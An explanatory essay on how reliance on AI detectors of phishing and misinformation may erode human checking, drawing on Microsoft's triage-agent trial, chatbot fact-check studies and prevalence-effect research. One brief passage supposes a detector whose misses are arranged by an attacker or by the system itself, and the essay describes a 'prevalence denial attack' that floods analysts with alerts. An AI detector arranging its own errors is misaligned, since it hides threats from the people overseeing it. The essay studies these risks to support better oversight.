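# Over-reliance on AI to detect misinformation and cyberattacks, and the loss of people's own ability to detect them

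## What AI detectors do and what is left to people

An AI detector is any AI system that judges whether an item is a threat. The item may be an email, a file, an event on a company network, a claim in the news or an image. Spam filters, the most familiar example, have existed for decades. In the past few years, language models have begun reading security alerts that human analysts used to read, and members of the public have begun asking chatbots whether headlines are true. The worry is that people who hand over this work will stop paying attention to it and lose the skill to do it. If a detector then went wrong, by accident or because an attacker had tampered with it, nobody might be able to notice. How serious this is depends on which items people still look at.

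### A suspicious email

Suppose someone sends an employee a message that imitates a supplier's invoice and links to a fake login page. The employee's organisation has a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems for attacks. Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says every SOC collects data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to real threats. Triage means deciding which alerts to close and which to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate, and Tier 3 analysts look for attacks that raised no alert.

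This example uses Microsoft's email products because Microsoft publishes a step-by-step account of how they work. A filter scores the message first. If the filter blocked it, the employee would never have to judge it, but this message gets through, and the employee is the first person to see it. If the employee is suspicious, they click a report button, which creates an alert. If they notice nothing odd, the security operations center (SOC) gets no report.

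Until recently an analyst would have read that alert. In November 2025, *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025) announced the general release of a triage agent that Microsoft's customers can have read it instead. The agent uses large language models to assess the email's wording and apparent intent, and it inspects links and attachments, typically within 15 minutes, according to the product's launch post, *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025). According to Microsoft's documentation, if the agent judges the email malicious, the incident stays open and an analyst investigates. Other software searches for similar messages and proposes remedies, which the analyst reviews and approves. If the agent judges the email harmless, it closes the alert itself.

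Most alerts end in that second way. According to cristinadagamah, more than 90% of the emails that employees report in most organisations are harmless, and the agent resolves these automatically. An analyst can still open a closed alert, read the agent's explanation and reverse the verdict, but the procedure doesn't require this. If the agent mistakes a real attack for a harmless email, the employee who reported it may therefore be the only person who examines it.

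Customers can also send an email they are unsure about to Microsoft for a second opinion. Human graders used to do most of this work, sometimes taking several hours. According to Pinkston, Microsoft now uses language models combined with older machine-learning models and some human review. The answers come with a warning that AI-generated content may be incorrect and that the customer should check it.

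### A dubious headline

A headline reports that a dam has burst, but the photograph below it shows a different flood from years earlier. Someone outside the United States posts both on Facebook.

According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company's technology predicts which posts are likely to be misinformation, using signals such as users flagging a post as false and comments expressing disbelief. Meta may show such a post lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it. Readers' doubts therefore help the software identify misinformation, much as the employee's report triggered the triage agent.

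A reader who is unsure can now ask a chatbot. On X, where the same headline will probably turn up, they can reply to the post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's chatbot, usually answers within seconds. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.56 million English-language requests of this kind to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren, who cite that count in *Fact-check?* (2026), collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Nearly nine in ten of the requests Grok answered were about whether a claim was true. Only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic, so readers might not ask about the old photograph.

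The answers give the reader little to check. Wack and Warren classified 30% as naming a source or giving a link, 60% as referring vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest as giving only a verdict. Such answers can still be good. In a test by Renault and colleagues on 188 posts, the verdicts of an older model, Grok-3, matched a professional fact-checker's 58% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59%).

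A human fact-checker may review the headline last. Fact-checkers who work with Meta choose what to review, and according to Meta's *Content fact-checkers prioritize*, they prioritize provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential. A false story about a burst dam would qualify, but one about a small town's council might not. The fact-checker may call sources, consult public data and authenticate the image, then rates the post. If the rating is "False", "Altered" or "Partly False", Meta labels the post and shows it to fewer people, according to its *Fact-Checked Misinformation*.

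This step is shrinking. Meta announced the end of the programme in the United States in January 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections. It is now testing the same system in Spanish-speaking Latin America, where notes may gradually replace the 14 organisations that still check posts for Meta, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of fact-checkers. Volunteers and fact-checkers mostly cover different posts. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* examined posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found corrective notes on 3.0% of those on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X. Meta replies that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did under the old US programme, which is compatible with Indicator's findings.

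Wack and Warren found about thirty answers from X's chatbot, Grok, for every questioned post that displayed a volunteer-written note. But *Asking Grok* (Bobek and colleagues, 2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges with the chatbot, found that its replies often have small audiences, whereas a displayed note appears under the post for everyone.

### Counting the errors

A detector can miss a real threat (a false negative) or raise a false alarm about a harmless item (a false positive). In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 10,000 emails, of which 100 are real threats.

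| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 95 caught | 95 false alarms | 190 |
| Detector clears it | 5 misses | 9,805 rightly cleared | 9,810 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Three measures come out of this table:

- **Recall** is the share of real threats that the detector catches: 95 of 100, or 95%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are real threats: 95 of 190, or 50%.
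- **Prevalence** is the share of real threats among the items someone examines: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure here. This detector is right 9,900 times out of 10,000, or 99%, but a detector that cleared every email without checking it would also score 99%.

How often an analyst finds a threat depends on which emails they read. An analyst who reads only the flagged emails finds a threat in half of them, while one who checks the cleared emails for missed threats finds one in about every 2,000.

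In real alert streams, threats can be far rarer than in the table. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that prevalence, a million alerts would include 100 threats. With the same error rates, the detector in the table would catch 95 of them but raise about 9,600 false alarms, and its precision would drop from 50% to about 1%. The security researcher Axelsson described this effect, the base-rate fallacy, long before language models, and it explains why SOCs get so many false alarms even when their tools are good.

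It also explains the pressure to have software discard alerts. Ndichu and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem in which the software must suppress at least a target share of all alerts while minimising the probability of suppressing a real threat. They say working systems are usually allowed to miss less than 2% of real threats, which means a recall above 98%. A miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, because it can let an intruder in, while a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time.

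An organisation can work out precision from the alerts its analysts investigate. Recall is harder to measure, because someone first has to find the attacks that were missed. Of the 536 IT and security professionals surveyed for *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 37% said they track their AI tools' precision and 25% said they track recall. Recall is also missing from vendors' figures. Pinkston reports that Microsoft's triage agent identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts and improved the accuracy of verdicts by 77%, but doesn't report how many attacks the agent closed as harmless.

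### How far delegation has gone in 2026

Most security teams now use AI, but many use it outside a defined workflow. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations. Of these, 79% said their workplace used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. SANS (2026) restates this as 79% of security operations centres (SOCs), but the survey counted people, some of whom may work in the same SOC. In Bromiley's survey, 78% said they actively use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. That sample leans towards adopters because every respondent's organisation was already using AI or planning to.

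In Bromiley's survey, only 7% of AI users called their deployment fully autonomous, while more than half were still running pilots or had tools they did not consider essential. Without human review, 49% were confident in AI to classify threats and 37% to triage alerts, but only 30% to confirm that a threat is real. Bromiley drew the same contrast in an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*. The extra caution about confirming threats is odd, because Microsoft's procedure already has an analyst review the emails that the agent calls malicious, but not those it calls harmless.

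Organisations delegate alert triage to AI mostly because they receive more alerts than people can investigate. According to SANS's summary of *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a mid-sized organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day and spends ten minutes on each needs 750 hours of work a day, or nearly 94 full-time analysts who never take a break. A vendor sponsored the paper, which makes the case for buying such tools, but the arithmetic is correct. Fuchs adds that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated. Any fair account of what people lose by delegating has to start from the fact that AI triage of those alerts replaces no one's work.

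People outside the security operations center (SOC) still matter in detecting attacks. User reports trigger a response in 77% of the SOCs in Crowley's survey, and automated alerts from the central logging system do so in 78%.

Delegation to AI is at a much earlier stage with news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across the countries it surveys use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year before, and 1% call it their main source. A third of these users, or roughly 3% of everyone, ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. Use did not rise in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette's report on the same research. In 27 countries where 9% use chatbots for news, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to the source, though people tend to overstate their good habits.

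### The argument in five premises

The argument that all this delegation is dangerous runs as follows.

1. When an AI detector checks, people check less. They give its verdict more weight than the other evidence warrants (automation bias), or they stop looking because something else is looking.
2. Rare threats are harder for people to see. The fewer real threats there are among the items a person examines, the more of them that person overlooks.
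3. Unused skill fades, or people never learn it. Experienced people lose the ability to detect threats themselves (deskilling), and beginners never get the practice that would have taught them.
4. A detector's misses produce no signal. A false alarm lands on somebody's desk, but a missed threat sits among the cleared items and looks like the rest of them.
5. So a failed detector can go unnoticed. This holds for a mistaken detector, which errs without anyone intending it, and for a subverted one, whose errors an attacker, or the system itself, has arranged.

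People who do this work already warn against relying too much on AI. One respondent told Bromiley that the team treats its AI as a digital intern and checks its work, because otherwise the team would lack the skills to cope when the AI fails. Crowley concludes that AI performing badly is less of a risk than the chance "that no one will know when it does."

The fifth premise is really the conclusion, and it depends on claims about both the detector and its users. Premise 4 is that the detector's own output does not reveal the failure. The first three premises concern the people who might notice it instead, and it matters which of the three is true. A warning could quickly restore the attention of people who merely check less, but it would not help those who have lost the skill or never had it. Even an alert, well-trained analyst would struggle to find misses because they are rare, and they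 become rarer as detectors improve. If the recall in the table rose from 95% to 99%, someone searching the cleared emails would have to read nearly 10,000 to find one miss.

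## Trusting the AI when it says there is no threat

The argument's first premise covers two habits. Automation bias is giving the AI's verdict too much weight, as when an analyst notices that a sender's address looks wrong but closes the report because the AI called the email harmless. Complacency is checking less because one trusts an automated system to check, as when an analyst relies on the AI's verdict and never opens the email.

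Calling someone complacent implies a standard for how much checking is enough. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure the habit, reports that definitions generally require that a person is monitoring an automated system, that they monitor it less often than some norm requires, and that performance suffers. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, which makes it hard to judge from outside, because someone who rarely checks a detector that is almost never wrong may be using their time well.

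*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated system failed to detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice. In email triage, an omission error lets an attack through, while a commission error usually means acting on a false alarm, for instance by blocking a supplier's genuine invoice. The two kinds overlap when a detector explicitly calls an attack harmless and gives reasons. An analyst who reads the reasons and agrees has followed wrong advice, as in a commission error, but the attack still gets through, as in an omission error.

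*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a controlled comparison of people who wrote prescriptions with and without software meant to warn them of mistakes. Correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a real mistake, participants missed 28.7% more mistakes than people without the software. Participants using the software made more omission errors (missing a real mistake) than commission errors (following a false warning), but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

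Training may give people some protection against over-trusting AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on easy items, after adjusting for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies that found complacency in experts as well as novices, so professional analysts may be susceptible too.

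### Microsoft's trial with professional analysts

Bono (2025) studied this question with security professionals in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested the company's own triage agent.

The trial randomly assigned 167 analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups. The control group (52 people) triaged emails in random order, without AI. The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails the agent flagged as malicious first in the queue. The "Blind" group (59) worked through emails in the same order as the Aware group but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

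The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would react. To create a missed threat, Bono took a malicious email, switched the agent's verdict to harmless and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar genuine email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a real Microsoft 365 email.

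Each analyst triaged 25 emails. The agent had correctly marked four as malicious and 19 as harmless. The other two were planted errors, one a malicious email marked harmless and the other a harmless email marked malicious. Bono told the Aware group that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it marked an email malicious and about 95% of the time when it marked one harmless, which was true of their queue. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless one.

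| Email | Agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The two groups treated emails that the agent called malicious in about the same way, and neither difference in the first two rows is statistically significant. The Aware group also spent about 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. Bono concludes that analysts don't simply accept the agent's verdict when it calls an email malicious, and the data support this.

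The agent's "harmless" verdicts had a much larger effect. The Aware group missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent called harmless, while the control group missed 17% of the same emails. But seeing the verdicts also reduced false alarms. The Aware group wrongly called 14% of the emails that the agent correctly called harmless malicious, compared with 35% in the control group.

These two changes go together. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, distinguishes between people's ability to tell threats from harmless items and the amount of evidence they want before raising an alarm. On the emails that the agent cleared, the usual measure of that ability, d′, works out to roughly 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the Aware group. The Aware analysts were therefore nearly as good at telling the emails apart, and mostly wanted more evidence before contradicting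 a verdict that an email was harmless. That is reasonable for people who have heard that such verdicts are 95% correct.

The verdicts may not explain the whole gap. The flagged emails came first, so only one in 20 of the remaining emails was malicious, and people overlook more threats when threats are rare. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the two causes, but Bono reports the response to planted errors only for the other two groups. The numbers are also small. Each analyst saw one planted miss, so the gap is about 26 of 56 people against 9 of 52.

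### Closing "harmless" verdicts without review

Microsoft's product already closes the reports that the agent judges harmless. Bono argues that this is the right policy because analysts mostly defer to the agent's harmless verdicts, so having them review those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

But the Aware analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses. If nobody reviews harmless verdicts, all of those attacks get through. The risk therefore depends on how often the agent misses attacks outside the trial. Bono set its recall at 80% in the analysts' queues and says this "aligns closely" with Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples. That would mean missing about one malicious email in five, far more than the 2% that Ndichu and colleagues give as the usual limit for working systems. A perfect score on 11 malicious emails is weak evidence of higher recall,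 because a detector with 80% recall would catch all 11 about one time in twelve.

Suppose employees report 100 malicious emails. At 80% recall, the agent flags 80, and analysts confirm about 70 of those. If nobody reviews the other 20, the total is 70. If analysts review them and perform as they did in the trial, they catch about 11 more, for a total of 81. The control group, which had no AI, caught 79%. Bono found no statistically significant difference in recall between the control group and the Aware group without review, so the trial doesn't prove that the policy of not reviewing unflagged emails lowers protection. It also provides no evidence that the policy raises protection, unless the agent's recall is much higher than 80%.

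Microsoft advertises that the agent gives a 6.5-fold improvement in malicious emails found per minute of analyst time and a 77% improvement in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Both figures are based on the assumption that the agent makes no errors and that analysts skip everything it clears. With 80% precision and recall, and with malicious emails making up 20% of reports, the 6.5-fold improvement falls to 3.1-fold. That is still a large gain, and Bono attributes more than four fifths of it to analysts having fewer harmless emails to read.

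Reviewing the cleared emails would give up much of that gain. In the trial's queue, one cleared email in 20 was malicious and analysts caught 54% of those, so they had to review about 37 emails to recover one attack. Aware analysts spent 1.8 minutes on a harmless email, so each recovered attack took over an hour and came with about five new false alarms. (Bono's table gives the time in seconds, presumably by mistake, since nobody could triage 25 emails in under a minute.) Only about 12% of the emails that Microsoft's employees report are malicious, and at that rate recovering an attack would take around two hours, or nearer 20 if the agent's recall reached 98%. Bono's case for skipping review therefore gets stronger as the agent improves, but at the accuracy the trial assumed, finding a live attack could be well worth two hours.

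### Chatbots' verdicts on headlines

Early research found that AI fact checks didn't help readers much. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact checks by humans, and a control group saw neither. The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

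ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but did much worse on the true ones. It labelled 15% of them true and 20% false, and gave uncertain answers about the other 65%. Readers' belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT labelled them false, and their belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its answer was uncertain. Readers apparently took the lack of a clear "false" as some evidence that the headline was true.

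Those results came from an old model that often lacked information about recent events. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two experiments with 705 people and GPT-5.1, which could search the web. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers gave the chatbots left-leaning or right-leaning sources and personas, but the chatbots still judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by about one point and lowered trust in false headlines by about 0.8 points.

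Wrong verdicts also changed how much people trusted headlines. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point, as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. When it missed a false headline by calling it true, trust rose by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. These effects were much smaller than that of a correct verdict, so participants seem to have resisted misses to some degree, much as Bono's analysts did. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from thinking again. Still, with chatbots this accurate, the average participant ended up better informed. The earlier result probably differed mostly because of the model used, since ChatGPT had recognised only 15% of true headlines, as He and colleagues point out.

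### Unlabelled posts

Most people who scroll past a headline never ask a chatbot about it, but they may see warning labels on some posts and not on others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked in *The Implied Truth Effect* whether posts without a label then seem truer because readers assume somebody has checked them. If so, readers across a whole platform would be making omission errors.

The researchers showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The warnings lowered the average perceived accuracy of labelled false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average for false headlines without a warning rose to 0.229, and the average for true headlines also rose slightly. This side effect was tiny, though about a third as large as the effect of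 the warning. When the researchers asked some of the participants who had seen warnings, 21.5% said that unlabelled headlines had been checked and verified.

In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, researchers put a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines and asked participants which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. With stamps, the figure fell to 16.1% for stamped false headlines but rose to 36.2% for unstamped ones. This happened even though the instructions explained that an unstamped headline might be unchecked. The effect slightly reversed when the researchers also stamped some true headlines "TRUE", which made it clear that the unstamped ones were unchecked.

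Pennycook and colleagues also prove that a perfectly rational reader would show the implied truth effect. In their second experiment, 12 of 16 false headlines carried a stamp, which left 16 true and 4 false headlines without one. A reader who started at even odds should have concluded that an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true. This inference weakens as fewer false posts are labelled. Indicator found corrective notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that AFP had fact-checked. If a platform labelled 3% of false posts, the chance that an unlabelled post was true would rise from 50% to just under 51%. A missing label is therefore nearly worthless as evidence on real platforms, but an unlabelled post there looks the same to the reader as one on a thoroughly checked platform, where it would be good evidence.

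Labels that identify AI-generated images cause a related mistake. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with images. The labels made participants less likely to believe claims posted with AI-generated images, whether the claims were true or false. They also made participants more likely to believe false claims posted with human-made images, which had no label. Even if every AI-generated image were labelled, a missing label would be no reason to believe a claim, because the label only describes how the image was made. An old photograph of a real flood, posted with a false story about a burst dam, would correctly have no AI label and might look more trustworthy as a result.

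### Losing the option of "I don't know"

An analyst who can't tell whether an email is malicious can leave the alert open and ask a colleague. Deferring to AI could do harm by making people less likely to notice that they are unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

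In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with access to it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. Across the experiments without money at stake, people with access to AI gave correct answers 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the only one of these experiments that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, access to it must have led some of them to miss questions they would otherwise have got right.

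A small financial incentive helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less and were right more often, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the results were much the same.

Relying on the AI may have been sensible, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong. The participants didn't know that the model was bad at film trivia, and a person who has found chatbots right about most things has some reason to believe them about a uniform. The experiments do show that participants didn't recognize from the advice itself that it was unreliable. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI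 is usually right, as a good detector is.

### When deferring is rational

Experiments with planted errors test only the cases where trusting the AI is a mistake. People who follow a detector that is usually right will do worse when it is wrong but better the rest of the time, and may be more accurate overall. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises research by Chen, Zahedi and colleagues in which people who relied more on detection tools were better at avoiding phishing websites. People can also rely on AI too little. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. They were right 66% of the time, so on average they would have done better to copy it.

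Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. They assume a person who knows how accurate an AI is, updates their beliefs correctly on its advice, and then decides how much more evidence to gather before acting. Gathering evidence takes time and effort, so good advice may lead the person to gather less. Let G(b) be the expected value of the final decision for someone who starts with belief b and gathers only the evidence that is worth the effort. Advice can lead the person to one of several new beliefs, which average out to the original. If G is convex, its average over the new beliefs is at least as high as its value at the original belief, so advice never makes decisions worse on average. G is always convex when there are only two possibilities, such as malicious or harmless, so in that case the person may check less and miss more of the AI's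 errors but still decide at least as well on average.

The guarantee can fail when there are three or more possibilities. In Chen and colleagues' example, a treatment helps patients in a severe condition a lot and those in a mild condition a little, but harms patients in a third condition. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have led to a better decision. Security alerts can have this structure too, since a mass-mailed scam and a targeted intrusion call for different responses.

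In Microsoft's trial, an analyst who accepted the agent's verdict without checking on all 20 emails it cleared would have earned 19 points. The Aware group's error rates imply about 18.5 points on those emails, and the control group's about 15.7. By the trial's scoring, the Aware analysts deferred slightly too little.

That result depends on counting a caught attack as worth four correctly cleared emails. Reviewing a cleared email is worthwhile when

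q × h × L > (1 − q) × f × C + t

where q is the share of cleared emails that are malicious, h the share of those that the reviewer catches, L the cost of a missed attack, f the share of harmless emails that the reviewer wrongly flags, C the cost of a false alarm and t the cost of one review. With the trial's figures (q = 5%, h = 54%, f = 14%), review pays if a missed attack costs more than about five false alarms plus 37 reviews. A stolen password that lets an intruder into the company's network would cost far more than that. A crude scam might cost nothing, since the employee who reported it was already suspicious, although colleagues may have received the same message.

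The reviewer could also correct only the AI's obvious errors instead of judging every email afresh. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, without further assumptions, any fixed rule for combining two parties' predictions will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The theorem leaves room for a reviewer who corrects only obvious errors. Bono's planted misses were a hard test of this role, because Bono made sure that nothing in the false explanations obviously conflicted with the emails. People could also decide before they see the AI's verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports this option, finding that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy.

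All of these calculations depend on knowing how often the detector's harmless verdicts are wrong. Bono gave analysts this information, but only a quarter of the professionals in Bromiley's survey track recall, the share of attacks a detector catches. Most analysts who defer to a harmless verdict therefore can't know whether the detector misses 2% of attacks or 20%.

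## Why rare threats are harder for people to see

Someone who distrusts a detector and checks its work may still miss the attacks it lets through. Two effects contribute to this. People's attention falls the longer they keep watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. They also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect.

### Time on watch and rarity

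In the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force asked why its radar operators were missing submarines, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

Researchers trace complacency to a different cause. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people several flight-simulation tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People did well when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Fatigue alone wouldn't produce this pattern, since everyone spent a similar amount of time monitoring.

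In *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues looked for the vigilance decrement in a simulated security job with no automated detection to rely on. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers watched lists of network addresses and pressed the spacebar when a new entry matched an earlier one. They detected about 80% of matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last.

The experiment also varied how common the matches were. Volunteers caught 83% when a fifth of the updates contained a match, and 72% when one in 20 did. But nearly all of that difference came from the people who saw 16 updates a minute, who caught 77% of common matches and 56% of rare ones. At eight updates a minute, both groups caught about 89%. With six people in each condition, these results are only suggestive, but rarity may reduce detection mainly when people are rushed. *The WACDT, a modern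 vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) adds that the US Air Force's simulations no longer reflect the mental load of modern network defence.

A match in that experiment disappeared after a while, but an email stays on the screen until its reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and cancer screening. The vigilance decrement is therefore probably a bigger problem for people watching live network traffic than for people working through a queue of reported emails.

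Misinformation and cyberattacks can both be harder for people to detect when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started modern research on this "prevalence effect". When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals miss fake IDs when fakes are rare.

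### More caution or less attention

Most researchers think people miss rare targets because they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's thresholds for reporting a target were much higher when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

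Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect.

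The difference affects what an organisation should do. A break might help someone whose mind has wandered, but it wouldn't change the mind of someone who has sensibly concluded that almost every email is harmless. However, people whose minds have wandered should also become worse at telling targets from other items, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop in that ability. Mind wandering probably causes some of the misses, but I would need more than one experiment to conclude that it causes most of them.

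### Experiments with phishing emails

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the prevalence effect with email. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell increasingly fast as attacks became rarer. This implies what Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox", in which the more attacks an automated filter removes, the more likely people are to miss each one that remains.

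The evidence behind the paradox is thin. The sample was 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). At the 1% rate, each participant saw only three attacks, so if the three groups were equal in size, the key result depends on about 33 attacks.

Later studies had different results. Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding in a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, using real emails and a larger set of them, with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The groups didn't differ significantly in their miss rates, thresholds or ability to tell phishing from genuine email. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, did find an effect, but on people's ability to tell the emails apart, which rarity usually doesn't affect in visual search. Their participants detected phishing at close to chance levels throughout,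 so rarity had little room to reduce that ability.

The prevalence effect is well established for images and plausible for email, but these studies don't show how large it is for email. If it is large, attackers could exploit it. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", in which an attacker floods a network with harmless events that set off automated alarms. Analysts can easily dismiss each alarm, but the flood makes real attacks a smaller share of the alerts they read.

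### The best threshold

Signal detection theory explains why missing a larger share of threats can be the right policy when threats are rare. Suppose each email makes its reader suspicious to some degree. Suspicion levels for harmless emails follow a bell curve, and those for attacks follow an identical curve shifted upwards. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If d′ is 2, the average attack looks more suspicious than about 98% of harmless emails.

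The reader must decide how suspicious an email has to look before they report it. Let p be the prevalence of attacks. Reporting is worthwhile when

p × (likelihood of this much suspicion from an attack) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (likelihood of this much suspicion from a harmless email) × (cost of a false alarm)

Rearranging this gives the rule for the best threshold. The reader should report an email when its degree of suspicion is more than β times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless email, where

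β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

That threshold lies d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the average harmless email on the bell curves. The results below are for Sawyer and Hancock's three attack rates, with d′ = 2 and a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Prevalence | β | Threshold (standard deviations) | Attacks missed | Harmless emails reported |
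|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.54 | 7% | 29% |
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.32 | 25% | 9% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% |

At 1% prevalence, the average attack doesn't seem suspicious enough to reach the best threshold, so a reader using that threshold misses more than half of the attacks, despite being no less skilled or attentive than at 20%. The same threshold would be best at both rates only if a miss at 1% were about 250 times as bad as a false alarm.

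### A filter that works and then fails

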